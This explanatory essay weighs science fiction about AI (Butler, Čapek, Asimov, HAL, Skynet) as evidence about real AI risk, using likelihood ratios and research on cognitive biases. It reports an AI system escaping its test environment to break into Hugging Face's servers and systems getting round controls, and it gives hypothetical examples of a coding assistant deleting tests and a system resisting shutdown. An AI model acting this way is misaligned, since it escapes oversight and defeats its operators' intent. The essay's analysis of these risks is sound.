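# What science fiction about artificial intelligence can and cannot tell us about real AI risk

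## Stories about thinking machines and the questions put to them

Science fiction consists of stories about imagined science or technology and how people respond to it. Thinking machines are one of its oldest subjects, and now that real computer programs hold conversations, write software and act on their own over the internet, people often compare them with the fictional ones. Some liken a real event to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer turns against humanity, to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Others call a feared event "just science fiction" to say that nobody needs to fear it.

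Both uses were common in 2026. In April Elon Musk, who was suing the AI company OpenAI, told a federal court in Oakland that "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome" and that he would prefer one like *Star Trek*, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Big Warning*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns AI Could Kill Us All, Raises 'Terminator' Fears* reported that the judge wanted less speculation and more law. In July an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in an Associated Press story that AsiaOne carried as *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi*, reported that 22 July had become known as Skynet Day, after the computer in *The Terminator*, and wrote that Skynet now "looks more like a forecast". James Cameron, who directed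 the film, had told CTV News three years earlier, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen", though BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* treats the line as a joke he made before his serious answer.

Equally prominent people dismissed the warnings. In September, Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, described fears of human extinction as "much more science fiction than science" (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). The investor Steve Eisman said on CNBC that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage" (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, granted that many people in the field had grown up on science fiction and enjoyed it, but found it "not helpful" for thinking about the risks (TechRadar, *Quote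 of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*). In a post, President Trump called the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities" a hoax (Gulf News, *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*).

Hardly any of these speakers argues from a film. Musk used one as shorthand for an outcome he fears for other reasons, and Ng used the name of a genre as shorthand for a claim without scientific support. The shorthand does harm when people treat it as an argument, because appearing in a film makes a danger neither more nor less likely. It is also vague, so someone can accept or reject "the Terminator scenario" without knowing which danger is meant. Trump's version has robots in the streets, while the Hugging Face break-in involved no weapons. Cameron's serious answer in 2023 concerned rival armies whose computers fight faster than any person can intervene. General Paul Selva,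 then the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, used "Terminator conundrum" in 2016 to mean weapons able to make life-or-death decisions before anyone had agreed on the law.

### A line of works from 1863 to 2013

Stories about artificial servants are much older than any machine that could have inspired them. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an account of a research programme on stories about AI, begins with the golden handmaidens the god Hephaestus forges in the *Iliad* and with Talos, the bronze giant who guards Crete in the *Argonautica*. Most of the stories people use in arguments about AI today came later and were inspired by industrial machines.

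In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. In it he applied the theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life and asked where the line of descent would lead. He warned that machines were improving so much faster than people that they would succeed humans and keep them as domestic animals. The letter was the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) to be written, as Butler explains in the preface to the revised edition. In the novel, a traveller finds a country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery because a scholar convinced them that it would one day become conscious and rule them.

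The works below followed Butler's.

| Year | Work | Plot | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | *R.U.R.*, a play by Karel Čapek | A factory sells artificial workers, for whom Čapek introduced the word "robot", until they rise up and kill almost everyone. | Revolt by a class of beings made to serve |
| 1940 onwards | Isaac Asimov's robot stories | Engineers work out why robots with built-in laws of conduct misbehave all the same. | Safety rules that conflict or misfire |
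| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills every astronaut aboard except one, who shuts it down. | Dependence on a machine that turns against its crew |
| 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | The United States gives a computer its nuclear missiles, and the computer joins its Soviet counterpart and rules by threat. | Control that people hand over and cannot take back |
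| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Skynet, a defence network, starts a nuclear war and sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. | Automated command of weapons by a system that treats people as a threat |
| 1999 | *The Matrix* | Machines that have defeated humanity keep people in a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies. | Subjection that its victims do not notice |
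| 2013 | *Her* | A lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which loves hundreds of others too and finally leaves. | Emotional dependence on a product |

Asimov's laws of robotics are discussed apart from their original stories more than any other idea in this fiction. The best-known version has three laws: a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Kanta Dihal, one of the Cambridge researchers, points out that there would be no story if the laws worked. She calls them a storytelling device, though readers sometimes mistake them for a proposal.

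A list of dangers leaves out science fiction's hopeful stories, and someone who wanted to argue that AI will turn out well could fill a table of the same length with them. Robby the Robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and the rubbish-collecting hero of *WALL-E* (2008) are all friendly, and Iain Banks's Culture novels imagine a society in which people live in comfort alongside artificial minds. Musk drew on both hopeful and frightening stories in court.

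### What the word "risk" covers

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI systems, which can come about in three ways. Misuse is harm that somebody intends and uses AI to cause, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to help write software that locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays. An accident is harm that nobody intends, caused by a system that does its job badly. For example, a dosing program trained only on adults' records recommends an adult dose for a child. In misalignment, the system pursues an aim that its makers or users did not intend, and it may do so very well. A programming assistant whose user wants the software to pass its tests can get that result by deleting the tests.

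Misalignment in this sense requires neither consciousness nor hatred, although films usually include both. OpenAI has disclosed six real incidents of worrying behaviour, including systems that got round controls and uploaded files on their own initiative, and Gulf News notes that the company now tracks such cases as misalignment. A real event can also fit more than one category. The July break-in looks like an accident because the test environment failed to contain the system, but it also looks like misalignment because the system did something its makers had not wanted.

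Some of the quarrel over *The Terminator* is less direct than it sounds, because the people involved are often discussing different kinds of risk. Skynet's war on humanity is a story of misalignment, whereas Cameron's own chief worry in 2023 was that governments would deliberately weaponise AI. Ng accepts that AI brings cybersecurity risks and objects only to talk of extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a similar view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that a fixation on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. So the criticism that a fear is science fiction, even where it is fair, applies to only one part of AI risk. *Her* fits none of the three kinds comfortably, because the operating system works as its buyers hoped and nobody abuses it, yet the hero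 is still badly hurt.

### Four things a story might be

People may cite a story about AI as a source of hypotheses, as a forecast, as a record of what its authors and audience imagined, or as a cause of what people later believed and did. The same film can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another, and each purpose requires different evidence.

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar who helped to lead the Cambridge programme, describes science fiction as a "vast body of thought experiments", which is the case for using stories as a source of hypotheses. A story used this way is a scenario, a course of events that its author offers for examination and not as a forecast. *2001* suggests that a system with reason to expect its operators to switch it off may act to prevent them. HAL's actions in the film are not evidence either way. To find out, researchers would have to put real systems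 in that position, somewhere a failure could do no damage, and count how often they try to prevent it. Testing whether fiction is a good source of hypotheses in general would mean checking whether people who work from stories identify risks that specialists miss with their ordinary methods, and whether those risks stand up afterwards.

Some stories also contain arguments, which are as strong as their premises whether or not they appear in fiction. The scholar in Butler's *Erewhon* argues that machines having little consciousness now is "no security" against their becoming conscious later. A mollusc does not have much either, he says, and machines have advanced extraordinarily in a few hundred years while animals and plants have barely changed. A reader can dispute the comparison or question whether the speed of past progress shows where it will end.

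A forecast states what will happen and by when, and ideally how probable it is. To test a forecaster, we need dated claims and a count of all of them, including the misses. The *Terminator* series starts badly by that standard. In the second film, Skynet goes into service on 4 August 1997 and attacks on 29 August, killing three billion people. *The Wreck of the World*, a novel of 1889, has its machines revolt in 1948. Nobody faults the writers for these dates, and rightly, because they were not making predictions. But a critic who excuses the misses for that reason cannot then count the resemblances as hits. Kellman and Bahr partly concede this later in the same story, where they call it unlikely that Cameron was sounding a warning and repeat the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream.

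As a record, a story is evidence about people, however the machines turn out. Butler was satirising Victorian England in *Erewhon*, so a historian can learn something about 1872 from it even if no machine ever becomes conscious. Famous titles, including the works above, are a poor guide to what a period imagined because they are only the ones that lasted. A researcher needs a corpus, a collection assembled by a stated rule, and scholars have built several to measure public images of AI. Beth Singler, another of the Cambridge researchers, says that young white men wrote most of these stories for readers like themselves. If she is right, a corpus of published fiction shows what that group feared and wanted, and a survey of the wider population might find something else.

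Both sides of the dispute claim that stories affect what people believe and do about AI. The publisher's description of the essay collection *AI narratives* (Cave, Dihal and Dillon, 2020) says the long history of such stories shapes how people develop, deploy and regulate the technology. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the same history for journalists' credulity about the extinction warnings of September 2026, and accuses the AI industry of exploiting it. Huang's remark about colleagues who grew up on science fiction implies a similar influence. These claims are plausible, but close reading of the stories cannot establish them. Testing them requires comparing people who encountered a story with otherwise similar people who did not, ideally assigned at random. Researchers cannot easily assign engineers and officials to groups, so evidence about them may have to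 come from letters, memoirs and drafts.

Stories can now reach language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, as well as people. A language model learns to predict and produce language from a large body of text, called its training data, which can include fiction. Dillon asks, "Whose stories, and which stories, will inform how AI interacts with the world?" An experimenter can study the effect of stories more cleanly in models than in human readers, by training two copies of a model on data that differ only in the stories included.

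If stories do have such effects, they are harder to use as forecasts, because a story may have helped cause the event it seems to predict. An engineer who builds a talking computer because she loved one in a film makes the film look prescient. A model that imitates the rebellious machines in its training data does the same for the stories about them.

### How much an observation should move a belief

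In all four roles, the difficulty is judging how strongly an observation counts for or against a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a dog barks on nine out of ten evenings when somebody is at the gate, and on one out of ten when nobody is. A bark then has a likelihood ratio of nine. If visitors come on one evening in ten, the odds of a visitor are one to nine beforehand. A bark multiplies those odds by nine, so the owner should now think a visitor is as likely as not. The neighbour's dog barks on nine evenings out of ten whether anyone comes or not, so its bark has a likelihood ratio of one and, however loud, is no evidence about whether someone is at the gate.

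Dihal mentions, with some alarm, that a hundred-page report by the US Navy referred to Asimov's laws. The reference is probably only slight evidence that the stories shaped naval thinking, because the report would be nearly as likely to include it if its writers had only wanted an example that every reader would recognise. Interviews with the writers, or a draft in which the laws changed a recommendation, would be much better evidence.

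The same calculation applies to *The Terminator* as evidence about AI risk. The observation is that a film about a murderous computer exists and drew large audiences. If studios would have been about as likely to make it in a world where AI was going to prove harmless, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the film supports neither Musk nor Ng. Such films would be evidence against the danger only if they were more likely to exist when the danger is unreal than when it is real, and nobody who dismisses the subject as science fiction has tried to show that.

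## Why a story written to entertain is weak evidence about the future

Studios and publishers choose plots they expect people to pay for. Few people, if asked, would call the resulting stories evidence about real machines, but people still reason from films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, named this habit generalising from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the world from events that an author invented. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk and made the full case in a 2007 essay, which Read the Sequences carries as *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

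### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time he raises the subject of advanced AI, the first response is a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody who responds this way thinks the stories are true, so their mistake is not obvious.

One reason a story is weak evidence about the future is that it follows a single line of events. A forecaster can give one outcome 45%, another 30%, and admit to having no idea about the rest, but a novelist has to choose. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody that tries to keep the probabilities in. As the hero boards an alien spacecraft, the weapon in hand is a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%), and there is a fair chance that the hero is somebody else. Even when the characters don't know what will happen, an author who thinks three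 outcomes equally likely must still write one of them. Readers cannot tell from the page whether an author thought the chosen outcome had a 90% chance or a 5% chance.

Each detail an author chooses also narrows the possibilities without evidence. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. He treats the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit claim, so the odds against it start at a 31-digit number to one. After 98 bits of evidence the odds against are only four to one, and ten more bits would make them 256 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to single out this possibility from the many others. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step, because a screenwriter picked the possibility for them. The figure of 100 bits is illustrative, not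 measured, but the argument holds for any large number.

Starting from a film also determines which question people debate. Yudkowsky calls that question "The Matrix: Yes or No?" A person who answers no is still discussing robot armies, a long struggle and which side will win, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI might have, how far the outcome depends on how things begin, or what anybody could do about it. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as though it had no other choices.

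Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people remember fiction as if it were history. When he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a precedent. They plainly don't take it for a prophecy, since nobody hid in a shelter on the date *Terminator 2* gives for Skynet's attack. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself. Someone had argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not expect links between brains and computers to add much to intelligence, because the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* is not very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the traveller nor the hardware existed. He sees a similar mistake when talk of brain implants makes people think of the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*. They wonder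 whether the future will contain Borg instead of asking how anyone would know that implants make people less kind.

Some of these complaints are points of logic, namely that a story cannot express probabilities and that unsupported details make it less likely to come true. Others are psychological claims about how films affect people's questions and memories, and for these Yudkowsky relies mostly on conversations he has had.

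### What a plot needs

Yudkowsky borrowed one of his examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described a related problem five years earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is about dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. In it, Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending might be much more probable than one in which heroes beat off monsters or robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch, so hardly anyone films it. People who judge what is realistic by what they have seen on screen will overrate dramatic possibilities and find dull ones far-fetched. Bostrom called this good-story bias, the tendency to find a course of events more likely because it makes a better story.

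Sudden extinction is one of several things that make poor drama. Most thrillers about AI meet the same few dramatic requirements, and each requirement distorts the portrayal of AI risk in a different way.

| What the plot needs | How writers supply it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| A visible enemy | They give the AI a body or a face, or at least HAL's red camera lens. | Many small software errors on many computers do not look like a catastrophe, even if together they amount to one. |
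| A readable motive | The machine hates people, fears them or wants to rule them. | Audiences look for malice and overlook a system that does damage while pursuing a badly stated aim. |
| A fight humans can win | The machine has a weakness, or sends one cyborg when it could send a thousand. | Audiences expect a long and fairly even war. They do not picture a fault that engineers fix in an afternoon, or an opponent that nobody could resist. |
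| A human-sized cast | A handful of people build the machine, fight it and stop it. | Companies, regulators, suppliers and millions of customers drop out, along with the effects of their separate decisions. |
| A climax | Everything comes to a head within hours, and somebody gets a last chance to act. | Harm that builds up over decades has no such moment, and neither does harm that is over in an instant. |

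Some good films break these rules. *Colossus* ends with the computer in control, and *Her* has no enemy. But writers are under pressure to follow the rules, and one exception does not correct the impression left by fifty films that follow them.

Bostrom suggests correcting for good-story bias by raising our probability estimates for boring possibilities and lowering them for exciting ones. He thinks this would shift probability towards disasters that are hard to turn into a film and might raise the total probability of disaster, so the bias may not be a reason for calm. He doesn't say how large the correction should be, and could hardly have done so, because he introduces the bias as a supposition and calls research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy". *Good-Story Bias*, by Crowley, PeerInfinity and colleagues, attributes the bias to people shaping their predictions into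 good stories when nature does not work that way. This doesn't make a prediction more likely to be true because it is dull, and someone whose expectations were not influenced by films has no need to make the correction.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail to a story often makes it feel more probable, when it should feel less so. This makes good-story bias harder to resist.

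The probability that A and B are both true equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second number is never more than one, so the pair can never be more probable than A alone. People who judge the pair more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second description cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

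The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having another group rate each statement separately on a scale from one to nine, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. The error was less common when students had to choose which statement to bet on (56%), and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36% on the rating scale). Later researchers have found the Linda effect again, though not with every character sketch they tried, and how often people make the error depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks.

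Linda's story concerns the present, but Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test better suited to stories about the future. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion. He also asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

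In another of these experiments, the added detail was a motive, which is the detail screenwriters take the most care to supply. Students read about Mr P., a mild and secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. The other group's list added that he did it to stop the man talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. Similarly, a computer that attacks people because they tried to switch it off is easier to believe in than a computer that attacks people, even though the second description covers attacks for any reason, including that one.

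Films may also affect judgement by being easy to remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how readily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. The shortcut usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to search for by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters.

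The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because Tversky and Kahneman chose their letters from the eight consonants that are more common in third place. A person who followed the sensible rule that most consonants are more common at the start would also have got them wrong. The finding itself is solid. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that a project with about 2,900 participants found the same error in 2016. The explanation is more doubtful. Psychologists have tried to isolate the feeling of ease by asking people to list either a few examples of something or many, which is harder, and seeing whether the difficulty changes their estimates. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could account for all 200 significant findings in this line of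 work. If so, the feeling of ease may not be why people make the predicted mistakes.

In the 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many readers must have noticed an accidental nuclear war seeming more likely after they saw a film that portrayed one vividly. They offered this as common experience and did not test it. They also suggested that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, especially ones with different outcomes, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that films determine which question people ask. They quoted Kates (1962), who had found that people living on flood plains prepared for losses only as large as those from the floods they remembered. Nobody has an AI catastrophe to remember, so a film may be the most vivid example anyone has.

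### Putting numbers on it

Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely. A plot in the style of *The Terminator* might make five claims: a government gives an AI command of its nuclear weapons, the AI comes to treat its operators as a threat, it responds by starting a war, enough people survive to form a resistance, and the AI builds robots in human form to hunt them. Suppose, very generously, that each claim is 60% likely if the ones before it are true. The first is then 60% likely, the first two together 36%, and all five about 8%, so the full plot is unlikely even though each step is more likely than not.

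The result applies only to the plot as a whole. Critics can't use it to measure the danger from AI, because the film shows just one of the many ways a disaster could happen. If there were twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of a catastrophe would be 20%, even though every story about one route would be 99% likely to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, which requires a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail, which can happen in many unlikely ways.

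Careful non-fiction has to pass the same test. In an appendix, Bostrom gives an eleven-step argument that evolution among machine minds might gradually eliminate everything people value. He describes it as something like a suggestive narrative without the literary embellishments. To judge how likely the conclusion is, the reader has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If the conclusion needed all eleven and each was 90% likely given the earlier ones, it would be about 31% likely. Some of Bostrom's steps are close to certain, so the true figure for his argument could be higher.

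Suppose someone thinks, before considering any films, that there is a 10% chance, or odds of one to nine, that AI systems will one day turn against people on a large scale. If writers would produce stories about AI revolts equally often whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is one, so the existence of those stories should leave the estimate at 10%.

A popular film about an AI revolt may be slightly more likely to appear if the danger is real, because writers talk to engineers, who might be worried about it. If the film had a 60% chance of appearing in a world with the danger and a 50% chance in a world without it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. Starting odds of one to nine would become 1.2 to nine, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 12%. Further films would add much less evidence, because writers see one another's films, and once one revolt has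 made money, the next is nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Ten films with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability to about 41% only if their writers had reached the plot independently.

### "That's just science fiction"

A danger's resemblance to a film is also a poor reason to dismiss it. Even if revolt stories were more common in worlds where the danger is unreal, by the same small margin as before, a 10% estimate of the danger would fall only to about 8.5%. Criticizing someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* may be more justified, since that is a bad reason for the fear. But a person who gives up a bad reason should return to the estimate they would have had without it, not to a lower one.

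*Malevolent superintelligence?*, an undated opinion piece in City AM, is a useful example because it mixes dismissal with argument. It ends, "But AI rebelling against us? That's just science fiction." Its main target is Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), particularly its example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make endless paperclips. The piece objects that this example comes straight from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

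The comparison with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a good one, but the poem has no bearing on whether a machine could carry an instruction further than its user meant. Bostrom made that point in 2002 with hardly any story. In his example, people tell a very powerful system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. To answer him, a critic would have to show that the system's makers would not misstate the aim, that it could not gain so much power, or that someone would stop it in time. The poem also counts against the writer's claim that Bostrom's machines must be hostile, because the broom floods the house without being hostile to the apprentice.

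The writer then turns to fiction for reassurance, saying that all known myths and religions assume created things are more or less well disposed towards their creators, and asking why a machine would want to destroy its own. This is generalising from fictional evidence, which is as weak a basis for hope as it is for fear. Two other points in the City AM piece are real arguments, and neither depends on its last line. One is that AI shows no hint yet of general intelligence, which was a claim about the technology of the time and has to be checked again as the technology changes. The other is that several superintelligent machines might learn to cooperate as humans did, though machines that cooperated with one another would not necessarily cooperate with people.

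At the end of September 2026, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that many Americans hear of AI and imagine Skynet seizing the nuclear weapons and robots running around killing people, and that "that's just not gonna happen" (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). He is probably right that this whole sequence of events won't happen, for the reason the five-step calculation gives, but he is more certain than the calculation justifies. Vance then named two dangers he does take seriously, the help that advanced models give to hackers and the carelessness of developers. In the remarks that IANS reported, he did not discuss a system that pursues an unintended aim without killer robots, and his confidence about Skynet is not evidence about that danger.

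A critic can reject the film scenario and give a reason. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* also calls a "Hollywood-style war" unlikely, but its reason is that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, so in most scenarios people could stop a hostile system by cutting off one of them. A sceptical reader can ask whether people would notice in time, or agree to switch off computers that hospitals and banks were using. The answers may decide whether the argument holds, but the existence of Hollywood films about AI does not affect its strength.

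NDTV reports that Andrew Ng, besides using the phrase about science fiction, suspects the industry of stirring up fear for publicity and to influence regulation. This is a fair use of the likelihood ratio. If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not they believed them, the warnings are poor evidence. But a listener who discounts them should still believe whatever the other evidence supports. The suspicion also fits a company better than a researcher like Jacob Coxon, who had resigned that month.

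### What a good author can add

Defenders of fiction reply to Yudkowsky that a story can contain an argument that stands without it, as Butler's *Erewhon* does, and he largely accepts this. Retelling a story without its characters shows whether it contains such an argument. Retold this way, *2001* suggests that a system might stop its operators from switching it off because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. A reader can examine that reason without caring what happens to the astronauts. When the retelling leaves a good argument, the argument is the thing to cite, rather than the film. A film that leaves no argument was persuasive because of its acting and music.

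Stories might also be useful for raising possibilities that nobody had considered. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They objected only to using scenarios as the main tool for judging how probable an outcome is. Yudkowsky is harsher, and thinks the worst effect of other people's fictions is that they stop readers from imagining anything for themselves. The disagreement may be mostly about how many scenarios people consider. Someone who works through thirty different scenarios is unlikely to let one of them limit their thinking, but this could happen to a public that has seen the same three films.

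The most serious objection is that some authors extrapolate carefully. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science and thought hard about where computing was going, so it seems unreasonable to give his novels no more weight than a monster film. Yudkowsky answers that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, though he does not conclude that their choices count for nothing. Vinge chose to show a character as weak for reasons that may or may not include his best forecast, so a reader can give that choice a little weight.

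Some invented figures illustrate how weak the evidence from a novel can be. Suppose a careful novelist has a 60% chance of coming to believe that an AI revolt is likely if the danger is real, and a 40% chance if it is not. Suppose also that she has a 70% chance of writing a novel about a revolt if she believes one is likely, and a 50% chance if she does not, since revolts sell either way. The chance that she writes the novel is then 62% if the danger is real and 58% if it is not, a ratio of about 1.07. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate to about 10.6%. If she instead told the reader that she believed revolt was likely, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate would rise from 10% to about 14%. The novel is weaker evidence than her stated opinion because she might have written it even if she did not think revolt was likely.

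Readers of a novel about AI cannot tell which parts the author meant as a forecast. She may have included a weapon because she expects it to exist or because the plot needed one, and her robots may stand for workers or slaves and have little to do with machines. An interview, or an essay in which she gives a probability, is therefore better evidence than the novel. Only a count of her correct and incorrect predictions would show whether she deserves more trust than other people.

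## What literary scholars say the stories are about

Some authors never meant their robots or distant planets as forecasts. In *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin (1976) wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive", and she left prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. The people in that novel are androgynous. Le Guin explained that humans already are androgynous at certain times of day and in certain weathers, and that she did not expect them to become so in a thousand years. She compared her method to a physicist's thought experiment. The writer supposes that something is so, sees what follows, and uses the result to describe the present world.

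Not everyone who makes science fiction shares Le Guin's view. HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, was partly a forecast. Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, quotes Kubrick as wanting to convey a world populated by intelligent machines, "as ours soon will be". He had consulted two scientists who expected such machines, the mathematician Irving John Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The studio promised in its publicity that everything in the film could happen within three decades.

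### What a scholar does with one text

Literary scholars usually work out what a story describes by close reading, studying its wording, its names, the order of its scenes and who gets to speak. Many also look at translations and the author's other writing. In *Prove You’re Not a Robot*, Jonathan Bolton (2024) reads Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* this way. He hears "dominate" in the name of Domin, the manager of the Robot factory. Because a visitor, Helena, mistakes Robots for people and people for Robots, he concludes that Čapek did not want too sharp a line between them. He also thinks a new translation makes the Robots too obviously mechanical when a stage direction calls their movements "choppy", since the Czech word can also mean brusque or regular. An actor who followed Bolton's reading might play a curt employee instead of a clumsy machine.

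Bolton also draws on evidence from outside the play. The Czech word *robota* could mean the days of work that a serf owed a lord, a duty the Austrian Empire abolished after the revolutions of 1848. In May 1920, six months before he published *R.U.R.*, Čapek reviewed a book about work and wrote that machines were "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary. The review is good evidence that he had slavery in mind. The word *robot* is weaker evidence, because Čapek's brother Josef suggested it and, as Bolton admits, nobody knows where Josef got it.

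A scholar can use close reading to show that a theme is present in a text, and anyone can check the quotations. It is harder to show that the theme is the main one. For that, the details should be more likely if the reading is right than if the story is about something else, which is the likelihood ratio again. Bolton warns against reducing *R.U.R.* to a single explanation, since Čapek lets several characters explain the Robots and never shows that one of them is right. We also cannot learn from close reading, however careful, what audiences in 1921 took from the play. Because the scholar picked the text, we cannot learn how common its themes were in other works either. And we cannot learn how intelligent machines behave, since Čapek had none to observe.

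### Tyrants, slaves, strangers and children

In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), Isabella Hermann interprets Skynet and the machine ruler of *The Matrix* as images of oppressive government that nobody can oppose. Her best evidence is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, in which an AI called Indra runs the world state that people run in Aldous Huxley's novel. Replacing the human rulers while keeping the tyranny suggests that AI was a convenient symbol for unaccountable power. Hermann also guesses that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities prosecute a bank clerk without telling him the charge, would turn the court into an inscrutable AI. Her earlier letter, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), describes *Ex Machina*, a film about a programmer who tests a humanlike robot, as a story of suppression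 and deception.

Slavery is an even older theme. In *Anatomy of a Robot*, Despina Kakoudaki traces artificial people from ancient myths to modern films and gives a chapter to "The Mechanical Slave". Her other chapters cover artificial birth, the mechanical body and stories about what it means to be human. In *We, Robot*, an American University interview about the book, she cautions against treating each robot story solely as a product of its period. For example, a critic who explained Skynet entirely by the Cold War could not explain why the Greeks had already imagined Talos.

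In *Robot jako cizinec* ("Robot as a Stranger"), Pavlína Tassanyi (2025) studies robots with the methods scholars use for national and ethnic stereotypes. Her main example is Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), about Andrew, a loyal robot servant who wants people to recognise him as human. Characters fear him although he is dependable, and Tassanyi argues that nothing in the story's world fully explains their fear. Asimov's readers knew this fear from earlier science fiction. People accept Andrew only as he takes on human traits, which she compares to the conditions that majorities set for minorities.

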